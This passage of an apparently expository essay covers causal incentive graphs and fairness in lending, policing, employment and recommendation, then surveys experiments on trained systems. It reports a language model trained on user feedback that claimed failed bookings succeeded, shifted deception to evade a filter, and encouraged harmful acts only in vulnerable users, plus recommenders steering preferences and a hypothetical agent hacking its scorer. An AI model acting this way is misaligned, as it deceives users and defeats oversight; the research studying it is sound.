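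Carey also warns that the tests could miss an incentive. Suppose people write posts before a recommender chooses among them. The graph then has no path from the chosen posts back to what people wrote. But if writers know that the recommender favours angry posts, they will write more of them. The graph has no arrow for this influence because it comes from the recommender's policy rather than its individual choices. If angry posts get more clicks, training could reward a policy of favouring them partly because of its effect on writers.

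This is worse than a false alarm, because the method's negative findings are otherwise its most reliable. Hammond and colleagues formalised influence diagrams with several agents in 2023, but Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives in them to future work.

### A loan over two rounds

Repeated decisions also create a problem for fairness. In lending, the graph over two rounds contains the path

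group → credit score → loan → later credit score → next round's data.

A fairness rule applied in the first round restricts who gets a loan, but it doesn't restrict what the loans do to people's scores. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this effect. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. Someone who repays with probability $p$ can therefore expect a change of

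$$75p - 150(1-p).$$

An invented example shows how a rule that looks fair can widen a gap. Strong applicants have a score of 700 and repay with probability 0.9, so a loan raises their score by 52.5 points on average. Weak applicants have a score of 550 and repay with probability 0.5, so a loan lowers their score by 37.5 points on average. In group A, 20% of applicants are strong, compared with 60% in group B. Group A makes up a fifth of all applicants.

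The bank earns 1 unit on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 4 on each default. It profits most by lending only to strong applicants, which means approving 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates. Compared with approving 20% of both groups, approving 60% of both earns the bank 16 units more from group B and loses it 12 on group A for every 100 applicants. The bank therefore approves 60% of both, including half of the weak applicants in group A.

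| | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loans | 580 | 640 | 60 |
| After the most profitable policy | 590.5 | 671.5 | 81 |
| After equal approval rates | 575.5 | 671.5 | 96 |

The gap grows under both policies, because more people in group B benefit from loans. But equal approval rates widen it further and leave group A worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody. A fifth of group A have defaulted on loans that the bank would not otherwise have made, and they now have a score of 400.

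Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied their model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers, but maximising profit did not, nor did equal approval rates among people who would repay. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the average.

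The bank's profit motive protects borrowers here because a default hurts the bank more, relative to its gain from repayment, than it hurts the borrower. With a cost ratio of four, the bank profits on average only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 4/5, while a borrower's score rises on average if that chance is above 2/3. If an applicant has a 0.75 chance of repaying, they can expect to gain 18.75 points from a loan, but the bank can expect to lose 0.25 units. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. The bank would then lend to applicants like this one and avoid those who would probably default.

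Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates can raise, lower or preserve a group's average score, so these results don't show that such rates are generally harmful. They also prove that equal approval rates do harm in fewer situations if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay. In the model, being refused a loan leaves a person's score unchanged, and the score is the only measure of welfare. But someone who used the money for an urgent operation might be glad of the loan even after defaulting.

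The second round also creates a problem for path-based definitions of fairness. A bank might argue that the credit score is a resolving variable because it reflects how reliably people repay. But in the example with equal approval rates, 36 of the 96 points in the gap came from the bank's own lending in the first round. If we accepted the score as a legitimate reason for the bank's later decisions, we would excuse an effect that the bank helped create.

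### From one step to many

Liu and colleagues studied a single step. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention over many rounds, and found that one-step analyses did not fully capture the long-term effects. Creager and colleagues (2020) proposed causal graphs as a common framework for such problems in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. Analysts who know the system's equations can simulate a new policy, and those who don't can sometimes estimate its effects from data collected under an old one.

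Later work built delayed effects into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains a classifier with limits on the harm its predictions cause later. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate the delayed impact from later data and use that estimate as a reward.

Designers who use such a reward deliberately create a path from the decision through people's later circumstances to the utility. MONA's short-sighted training removes paths of this kind. A longer horizon gives a system a reason to avoid later harm, but it can also give the system a reason to cause later harm that increases its reward. Which effect to expect depends on how well the reward measures people's welfare, and the graph doesn't show that.

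### Harm that training rewards and harm that it does not

Liu and colleagues mention another feedback loop, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2017. Police watch neighbourhoods with high recorded crime more closely, so they record more crime there. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year, and the police happened to record 55 of them in the north and 45 in the south. A model forecasts which district will have more recorded crime, and the police send 70% of their patrols there. If recorded crime is proportional to patrols, they might record 70 crimes in the north and 30 in the south the next year. The gap has grown from 10 to 40, although the districts are equally safe. If the districts differ in racial make-up, the gap in recorded crime between racial groups will grow too.

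Whether training rewards this depends on which records the developers use to score the forecast. If the police made those records before anybody acted on the forecast, no path leads from the forecast through next year's records to the score. The growing gap is then a side effect, and there is no control incentive on next year's records. Retraining the model each year still passes the distortion on, even though no single round of training rewards it.

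If the developers instead score the forecast against the records that follow it, every forecast comes true. If the model names the south, patrols go there and the police record more crime there. The same forecast would be wrong if it were scored against the records that would have followed the opposite forecast. Training now rewards the model for how its forecasts change the records, so there is a control incentive.

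The control test detects only the second kind of harm. The broader test for impact incentives flags the records in both cases, because the forecast influences the records and the score. But if an analyst draws only the current round, the graph has no node for next year's records, so neither test can find a problem. Similarly, if the bank in the lending example maximises profit from the current round, later credit scores have no path to its utility, so the damage to group A's scores is a side effect.

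### When a decision changes a protected attribute

Work can damage a person's health, a benefits rule that pays couples less can affect whether they marry, and a recommender can change a user's political opinions. Discrimination law in many countries protects at least some of these attributes. Unlike race, they can change in response to a decision, so the graph needs one node for the attribute's value before the decision and another for its value afterwards. The later node can lie on a path from one decision to the next. We then have to check whether training rewards the system for influencing the attribute and whether it rewards treating people differently because of it.

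Suppose an employer's system maximises total output by giving workers a heavy or a light rota in the first year and deciding in the second whether to renew their contracts. In the first year, a worker produces 107 units on the heavy rota and 100 on the light one. The heavy rota leaves 30% of workers ill by the second year, compared with 10% for the light one. In that year, a healthy worker produces 100 units, an ill worker 60 and a replacement 80.

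If the system may replace ill workers, it will. Every optimal policy then responds to health, so there is a response incentive. Health also lies on a path from the rota to output, and the numbers confirm a control incentive. To see what a ban on discrimination would do, we can fix the second-year rule and compare the two rotas:

| Second-year rule | Heavy rota | Light rota | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
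| Replace ill workers | 107 + 94 = 201 | 100 + 98 = 198 | Heavy |
| Renew every contract | 107 + 88 = 195 | 100 + 96 = 196 | Light |

If the system has to renew every contract, it chooses the light rota. When it could dismiss ill workers, it lost less by making them ill, so a fairness rule in the second year protects people's health in the first. An audit would have to examine both the rotas, where this benefit appears, and the renewals, which explain the harm.

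The example also shows that a control incentive doesn't always mean that the system gains from the harm. Under the first rule, if workers on the heavy rota stayed as healthy as those on the light one, total output would be 107 + 98 = 205 instead of 201. Illness lowers output by 4 units, but the system still chooses the heavy rota because of the extra output in the first year. The control test flags health because the rota's effect on health changes the score, whether up or down.

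Removing the control incentive can therefore make matters worse. If the designers treated health as delicate state and used a path-specific objective with the light rota as the default, the system would evaluate both rotas as if workers' health would be the same as on the light one. Even if it had to renew every contract, it would value the heavy rota at 107 + 96 = 203 and the light one at 196. It would choose the heavy rota because it would no longer count the harm of making people ill.

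The timing of the attribute also matters for counterfactual fairness. If a worker became ill on the heavy rota and lost her contract, we could ask whether the system would have renewed it if she had been healthy at renewal, or if she had been healthier before the first rota. In the second case, the heavy rota might still have made her ill, and she would have lost her contract anyway. A test based on her original health could then find no unfairness, even though the system dismissed her for an illness it had caused.

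## Where does the graph come from, and what if it is wrong?

The designers of a system know its inputs and objective because they chose them. If a program or a reviewer supplies the reward, the designers can usually also find out what the program reads or what the reviewer sees.

The arrows from race to high school and from posts to a user's opinions are claims about society and people, and nobody can check them by reading the system's code. The same is true of missing arrows. In the university example, we found gender to be a useless input only because we assumed that it doesn't affect education or grades.

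### Asking experts and searching the data

Analysts often get the graph's arrows from people who know the field, as Kareem and Çeliktaş did with two experts on lending. The experts agreed closely on which arrows belonged in the graph, but they could both have overlooked the same arrow.

Causal discovery instead infers arrows from patterns of independence in data. In the chain race → high school → education, race and education are independent once we know the school. A chain pointing the other way would leave the same pattern, and so would a fork with the school in the middle. Only a collider, in which both arrows point into the middle variable, would leave a different pattern. An algorithm can therefore learn that the three variables are connected in a line without learning which way the arrows point. People have to supply the directions that the data leave open, usually from the order of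 events.

Rho and colleagues combined the two methods to get a graph for COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They ran an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which allows for hidden common causes and returns every graph that fits the independences it finds in the data. They then ruled out arrows from a defendant's criminal record to their race, sex or age, and from the current charge to earlier offences. They warn that another algorithm could produce a somewhat different graph. They also expect that the results would have been entirely different if they had recorded race as Hispanic or not, instead of African-American or not.

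Discovery algorithms usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, not because two effects happen to cancel. Fairness corrections can break this assumption by design. The car insurer's fair formula, $X - A$, subtracts race from a driver's liking for red cars, so its predictions are independent of race even though race is an input. An algorithm given only these three variables would produce a graph in which race and the prediction both affect the liking for red cars. It would miss the arrow from race to the prediction and reverse the arrow from the liking for red cars to the prediction.

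Variables that stand in for one another cause a related problem. In the accident examples, recorded accidents depended either on a driver's district or on whether the driver appeared to belong to group B. If everyone in group A lived in the north and everyone in group B in the south, the two cases would produce identical data. An analyst would then have to rely on any drivers who had moved, and those few might be unusual in other ways.

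Coarse groupings such as the standard fairness model reduce the work because the analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows within each group of variables. But the analyst still has to decide which group each variable belongs to and whether any hidden variable affects several groups.

### A missing arrow

Kareem and Çeliktaş measured how much one mistake can matter. They generated 10,000 synthetic credit applicants whose overall statistics matched those published by the Palestine Monetary Authority, and in one version they added a direct penalty for women. Their measure, the causal harm rate, is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed only along the paths the lender declared unacceptable. They treated a rate above 0.05 as a failure.

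| Graph used for the audit | Causal harm rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 | Fail |
| Arrow from gender to outcome left out | 0.012 | Pass |
| False arrow added | 0.445 | Fail |

The discrimination was the same in all three audits. When the graph lacked the arrow, it contained no unacceptable path to measure, so the audit detected almost no discrimination. The extra arrow caused little error, because an arrow only allows for an effect, and the effect estimated from the data can still be small.

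Another version penalised applicants over 55 instead of women, to imitate discrimination through a proxy. Kareem and Çeliktaş report a rate of 0.386 for this version. But age doesn't depend on gender in their published equations, so it is unclear what path this harm could take.

### Who is in the data

A graph can also be right about the population but wrong about the data. Suppose half the applicants of each gender from some school are able and would get a grade of 75, and the other half would get 65. In the past, the university admitted all the men, all the able women and a third of the other women. It has grades only for students it admitted. Three quarters of the admitted women are able, compared with half of the men, so the admitted women have an average grade of 72.5 and the men have an average of 70.

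A model that minimises squared error on these records will predict 72.5 for women and 70 for men from the same school. The correct average for new applicants is 70 for both. Admission is a collider (gender → admitted ← ability → grade), and the records include only admitted students. Selecting on admission opens the path between gender and grade, which makes gender a requisite observation. An analyst who drew the graph for applicants in general would have concluded that gender was not requisite.

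*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that selection also undermines counterfactual fairness. Most models in this field assume that the random terms are independent and that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. These assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the men in the data had been born female, they would have looked, as a group, just like the women in the data. Ignorability is reasonable in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment. For law school applicants, it means that every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the entrance test if he had been born a woman, which would have been plainly false in the 1950s.

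The error can also hurt the people the method is meant to protect. Fawkes and colleagues imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the hours she can study. If she still did well enough to apply to law school, she would probably have been exceptional without the disability. The usual model instead compares her to an average applicant who isn't disabled.

They also derive a check that can prove such a model wrong, and they apply it to the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Men were about 2.1 times as likely as women to be in the dataset. If ignorability held, any woman in it would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census sample who worked and earned more than a small amount, so a woman who met those conditions was already certain to be included,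 and her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible. No model of the usual kind can therefore have the right counterfactuals for sex in these data.

Nabi and Shpitser used this dataset to test their restricted model, and Chiappa used it to test the corrected predictions. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the conditions that would guarantee the path-specific effects in those experiments don't hold. The reported accuracies are unaffected, but we can't be sure that the methods removed the intended effects. If the causal model is wrong in this way, a "counterfactually fair" predictor guarantees only demographic parity on the selected data.

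The check can provide evidence that the model is wrong, but not that it is right. Fawkes and colleagues also limited their analysis to birth sex, which is close to random in the whole population. They think ignorability is unreasonable for race even without selection, because children of different races are born into families that differ in education, wealth and neighbourhood.

### Bounds

When the graph and the data don't determine the exact value of an effect, they may still limit it to a range. Finding that range is called partial identification, and Rho and colleagues use it to bound measures of counterfactual fairness.

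Hidden variables could take any number of values, which would leave infinitely many models to search. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values is enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For four connected yes-or-no variables, the limit is $2^4 + 1 = 17$. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a model that fits the data and calculates the measure under it. In the COMPAS study, they discarded the first 2,000 draws, kept the next 4,000 and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the calculated values.

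For race, they counted a COMPAS score above 5 out of 10 as high. The spurious effect of being African-American on the chance of a high score was

$$0.2348 \;\le\; \mathrm{SE} \;\le\; 0.2771,$$

or between about 23 and 28 percentage points. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero.

Those zeros come from the graph rather than from measurement. The graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no directed path from race to the score, so the whole gap must come from hidden common causes. The spurious effect therefore equals the observed difference between the groups, 0.2544, which can be calculated without causal analysis. The interval is narrow because it reflects only statistical uncertainty. Plecko and Bareinboim, who allowed for a direct arrow, had found a significant direct effect of race on COMPAS predictions. The tool is therefore counterfactually fair to African-American defendants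 under Rho and colleagues' graph but not under Plecko and Bareinboim's.

Rho and colleagues don't consider the tool fair. They suggest that a hidden common cause might be something like a defendant's zip code, which the tool could infer and use against African-American defendants. They also describe the interval as the change we would see if a person's race were different. That can't be right, because changing race alone would change nothing in their graph.

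The graph left more uncertainty about the effect of a defendant's sex, which could pass through their record. The interval for this indirect effect ran from a few points below zero to about 17 points above, so Rho and colleagues could not tell its direction.

#### Bounds on harm

An average can also hide harm to particular people. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) bound the share of people whom an intervention makes worse off along each path. In one of their examples, a treatment harms half the population directly but makes up for it through a side effect. For the other half, the direct effect helps and the side effect cancels the benefit. Each path therefore harms half the population, even though nobody is worse off overall.

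Not even a randomised trial can measure these shares, because nobody gets both treatments. Suppose a trial finds that an old lending rule approves 60% of applicants and a new one approves 70%. We want to know how many applicants the old rule would approve and the new one refuse. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two approval rates, then

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1),$$

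which gives a range from 0 to 30%.

Yan and colleagues show that we can narrow such a range by calculating it separately for people with different characteristics and then averaging. Suppose approval falls from 90% to 50% for one half of the applicants and rises from 30% to 90% for the other. The new rule then harms between 40% and 50% of the first half and between 0 and 10% of the second. Overall, it harms between 20% and 30% of applicants, whereas the first range included zero.

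To bound the harm along a single path, we compare nested counterfactuals instead of the two rules. This requires also assuming that nothing hidden affects both the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee this, so bounds on path-specific harm still depend on the graph.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers add a hidden common cause to the model, gradually strengthen it, and check when the verdict changes. Kareem and Çeliktaş did this for the version with a direct penalty for women. Even at the greatest strength they tested, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 0.21, well above their limit of 0.05. On a real dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, they estimated a harm rate of 0.204 for the direct effect of sex, and the lower end never fell below 0.172.

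These results cover one yes-or-no hidden cause, up to a strength the researchers chose. They also start from a graph that includes the unacceptable arrow, so they do not cover the case where it is left out. Kareem and Çeliktaş note that the gap between men's and women's approval rates in the German data was only 0.087, and conclude that such gaps understate causal harm. But the two numbers measure different things, because the harm rate counts every decision that would change, while changes in opposite directions cancel in the gap.

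### Finding the decisions and the objective by experiment

It isn't always obvious which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, particularly in a system with several trained components. Kenton and colleagues find them by experiment. They change how one variable depends on its causes, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its behaviour adapts.

We can try this on the recommender that chose between a neutral post, worth 1.0 clicks, and a polarising one, worth 1.25. Suppose its designers can alter a simulator and retrain the system each time:

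| Does the polarising post change opinions? | Do opinions affect later clicks? | Clicks from the polarising post | Post the system learns to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.25 | Polarising |
| No | Yes | 0.95 | Neutral |
| Yes | No | 0.95 | Neutral |
| No | No | 0.95 | Neutral |

The system adapts to how posts affect opinions in the first two rows, but not in the last two, where opinions no longer affect clicks. Opinions therefore matter to the system only through their effect on clicks. The system would also adapt if we changed what produces clicks, even though nothing further depends on them, which marks clicks as a utility. If posts had no effect on anything, the system would have no reason to adapt its choice of posts, which marks that choice as a decision.

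Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under demanding conditions. The system must behave optimally in every altered environment, break ties consistently, and learn of each change. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which is realistic in a small simulation but not with real users.

The answer also depends on what we include in the system, as it did with a trained policy and its training process. A thermostat won't adapt by itself if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

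*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure relies on special variables representing how each ordinary variable depends on its causes, but Kenton and colleagues never define what qualifies as one. We can write essentially the same model with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical.

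### Tools that do not ask for a graph

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to make causally fair predictions without a causal graph. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary protected attribute that nothing else in the model caused. From each model they produced ordinary data and a second set of outcomes with the attribute's outgoing arrows cut. They then trained the network to predict the second set of outcomes from the ordinary data. To apply the network to a new dataset, a user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

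In tests on 600 synthetic datasets, 40% of the time no competing method did better than FairPFN on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other. Some competitors had access to the true causal model. On the law school and Adult data, changing the protected attribute moved FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.01 on average, and its accuracy was close to that of an unrestricted model.

FairPFN still relies on causal assumptions, which are now built into its simulated training data. Different causal models can produce the same dataset, and FairPFN in effect averages over them, giving more weight to those that were more common in its training data. When the researchers tested it on data where the attribute did have causes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and removed none of the attribute's effect. In the law school data, its predictions depended less on race but more on sex. The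 results on real data also rest on assumed causal graphs for the two datasets, and Fawkes and colleagues had criticised the usual causal models of both.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), language models draw the graph. Before starting a task, an agent builds a causal influence diagram of the task, with nodes for its possible actions and for outcomes such as a privacy violation. It reads the diagram as text before each action and can update it afterwards. In one task, a user asked a phone assistant to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. The agent with the diagram asked for consent first, whereas an agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted the risk but shared the code anyway.

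With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the method led the agent to refuse 80% of risky phone tasks, about three times as many as with the safety prompt. When the agent couldn't update its diagram, it refused only 37%, because many risks appeared partway through a task. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, it refused 47%, compared with 31% for a safety prompt, and updating the diagram made almost no difference. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action and made agents refuse some harmless tasks.

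Software checked the diagrams for loops and disconnected parts, but not for whether the arrows were correct. When a message on the phone contained a planted instruction, two of the four models sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents benefited from the causal structure or from thinking about risks more often. These diagrams describe what an agent should care about in a task, which may differ from what training rewarded, so we can't use them to find the agent's incentives.

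### Putting the graph on record

The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems such as those that score people's credit. Kareem and Çeliktaş intend their signed records to supply causal evidence for that documentation. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the lender's published graph, the applicant's details, the decision, the contribution of each path and an explanation of what would have changed the decision. The lender combines the fingerprints of these records into a structure that lets an auditor check a single record without downloading the rest and detect any later change to it. Their prototype produced about 4,120 records a second.

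The scheme relies on the lender to create honest records. It also protects the graph equally well whether the graph is right or wrong. In the test with the missing arrow, a lender could have published the faulty graph, signed every record and passed with a rate of 0.012. But because the graph is public, a regulator or a rejected applicant could see that it has no arrow from gender to the outcome and ask why.

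In the same test, leaving out a real arrow hid nearly all the harm, while adding a false one raised the measured rate by only 0.015. An auditor could therefore start with every plausible arrow from the protected attribute and require the lender to give evidence for each one it wants to remove.

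## Do trained systems behave as the graphs predict?

The graph tests describe optimal policies, but training rarely produces an optimal policy. A recommender's graph can show that changing people's opinions may increase clicks, but not whether a particular neural network has learned this after a given amount of training.

It isn't obvious what result would count against a graph test. If a trained system doesn't change a flagged variable, the test could still be right, because it shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive. If a system changes a variable that the test didn't flag, the change may be a side effect. The most informative experiments therefore compare two systems of the same kind, one trained with a path from its decision through the variable to its objective and one trained without it. The experiments on path-specific objectives and MONA made this comparison,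 and in both cases cutting the path weakened the unwanted behaviour.

### Why a learner may not follow its incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates an incentive from the behaviour it might produce. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, a classifier would score higher if it learned the answers to its final test, but developers keep those answers out of training, so the incentive stays hidden.

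A learner can also fail to pursue an incentive that is present in its training. The network may be too small or the data too scarce. In reinforcement learning, the system may never try the actions that would earn more reward. If a plan takes three unusual actions in a row and the system tries each of them 1% of the time, it will carry out the plan about once in a million attempts.

Conversely, a system can show the behaviour without having the incentive. A language model may learn to flatter in pretraining, because some of the human writing it learns to predict is flattery. A system may also learn a rule that happened to match the reward in training and keep following it when it no longer matches. For example, a recommender that learned to show polarising posts when they got the most clicks may keep showing them after users have tired of them.

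### Learners that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could do better by changing the data it would see next. One is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5.

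Each agent was trained on its present reward alone. In the causal graph, no path leads from an agent's move through the next round to its objective, so the agent has no control incentive on the next round, and its optimal policy is always to defect. Ordinary learners almost always defected, as predicted. But many agents learned to cooperate under population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has been cooperating tends to earn more than its defecting rivals, so the procedure tends to copy it.

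This result fits the theory if the graph covers the whole training process. The copying step selects agents partly for the effects of their earlier moves, so that graph includes the path, which a graph of one agent's objective leaves out. The result supports the advice we drew from Carey's work to include the whole training process in the graph.

Q-learning agents did not always behave as the graph predicts. Some agents learned to predict only the present reward of each move, with no copying between agents, and in three of five runs they still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Such an agent mostly repeats its last move, so it mainly experiences cooperating after cooperation, which pays 0, and defecting after defection, which pays −0.5. It can end up rating the two moves about equally, even though defecting pays more whatever happened last time. No optimal policy cooperates here, as the graph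 implies, but the agents that cooperated had learned a suboptimal one.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the cooperation by moving agents between copies of the game, so that a different agent collected the benefit of each cooperative move. The same method did not work well in their simulated recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later reused. In that simulation, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further than ordinary training did.

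The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a safety test on a weak model could miss behaviour that a stronger model would show. But drift also makes users easier to predict, so these learners' accuracy is partly a result of the drift, which makes it weaker evidence for this explanation.

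### Recommenders that plan ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Only the second recommender's causal graph has a path from today's recommendations through tomorrow's preferences to the reward.

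The simulated users' preferences moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, so a system that planned ahead could gain by steering everyone towards those preferences. To see whether this steering served the users, the researchers also valued the chosen items by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

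| Measure | Immediate engagement | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got more engagement and did worse on the other two measures, as we would expect from the graph. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. This was a side effect, since it had no incentive to influence preferences.

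The last column shows a recommender whose training objective gave equal weight to all three measures. It unsurprisingly did far better on the two measures of users' other preferences, since training rewarded it for them. Its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the recommender without the penalty, a loss that many companies would not accept voluntarily.

A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model of the users from their past choices and used that model to train and evaluate recommenders. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a company that relied on the model would have underestimated the harm.

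Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. The experiment shows that a learner can find and use a path through people's preferences, but it doesn't measure how often real recommenders do so.

### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the kind of reply that got a thumbs up more likely and the kind that got a thumbs down less likely. The researchers repeated this until users' satisfaction stopped rising.

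In one task, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book. This is an example of the earlier case of a reviewer who can be misled.

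In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made most of these users independent-minded and a few of them gullible, and only the gullible ones rewarded encouragement. An invented example shows how little a model might gain by treating the two groups differently. Suppose ordinary users approve of sensible advice 90% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while for vulnerable users the figures are 30% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, sensible advice for everyone earns an approval rate of

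$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 88.8\%.$$

Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises this to 90%. Every optimal policy therefore responds to signs of vulnerability, however few vulnerable users there are, but a learner might easily miss a gain of 1.2 points.

When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. This difference is good evidence that the reward produced the behaviour. If training had simply weakened the model's earlier safety training, we would expect it to give bad advice to everyone.

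The result also provides evidence about exploration. In most of the tasks, the model at first gave almost no harmful replies, and the training method could find better-rewarded replies only by random sampling. It still found them within a few rounds, perhaps because small changes in wording already earned slightly better feedback. But when the researchers lengthened the horizon to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond the level with one or two. Training had become unstable, so the learner couldn't make much use of any extra incentive the longer horizon created.

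#### Attempts to stop it

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead won approval by nudging users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

They also mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, but those tests were already poor at detecting the harmful models. A model that misbehaves with 2% of users looks normal if the test questions contain none of the cues that identify those users.

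The main weakness of the study is that language models simulated the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The researchers consider it unrealistic that, in one task, users enjoyed the harmful actions the model encouraged. The training produced similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Williams and colleagues also cite some supporting evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

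### Habits that acquire an incentive

Sycophancy is hard to attribute to an incentive because pretraining text already contains plenty of it. In 2024, Williams and colleagues considered it unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models came from reinforcement learning. Later work describes how training can reinforce a habit the model already had.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) starts from two features of training on human preferences. People say which of two answers is better, but not why. The model being trained writes the answers, so its existing tendencies shape the data.

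Suppose a model mentions a certain brand in 80% of its good answers and 20% of its weak ones. Raters compare one good answer with one weak one, always choose the good one, and don't care about the brand. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, only the good answer mentions the brand, and in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, only the weak one does. So when just one answer mentions the brand, that answer wins 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. A reward model, the network that learns to predict raters' choices, may then start rewarding the mention itself, especially if quality is hard to recognise.

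At that point, a path runs from mentioning the brand to the reward, and further training strengthens the habit. An analyst who drew only the final round would correctly find an incentive to mention the brand, but would not see that the habit came before the incentive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a similar process for agreement with the user, giving conditions under which preference data tilts the learned reward and that tilt makes the model's behaviour drift.

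Trained behaviour can also spread to situations where it was never rewarded. In the feedback experiments, harmful behaviour that a model learned in one kind of conversation often appeared in others. Williams and colleagues also let the trained models reason in writing before replying, which the models had not done in training, so this reasoning had never been rewarded. The models almost always justified their harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

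Incentives are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Suppose an agent broke into another company's computers to learn how the scorer in its evaluation worked. We might expect this if training had rewarded agents for influencing their scores, but the break-in wouldn't show that training had done so.

### Direct and indirect effects in finished systems

The experiments described so far concern influence on users or on future data. Recent fairness studies have measured how a protected attribute affects decisions along different paths. PopResume, by Yu and colleagues, audits language models that score résumés from 0 to 100. It examines 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race). In 80 of them, the résumé neither stated the attribute nor included a photograph.

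| Statistically significant effect | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't show the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies such as names | 53 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that roughly cancel | 6 of 120 |

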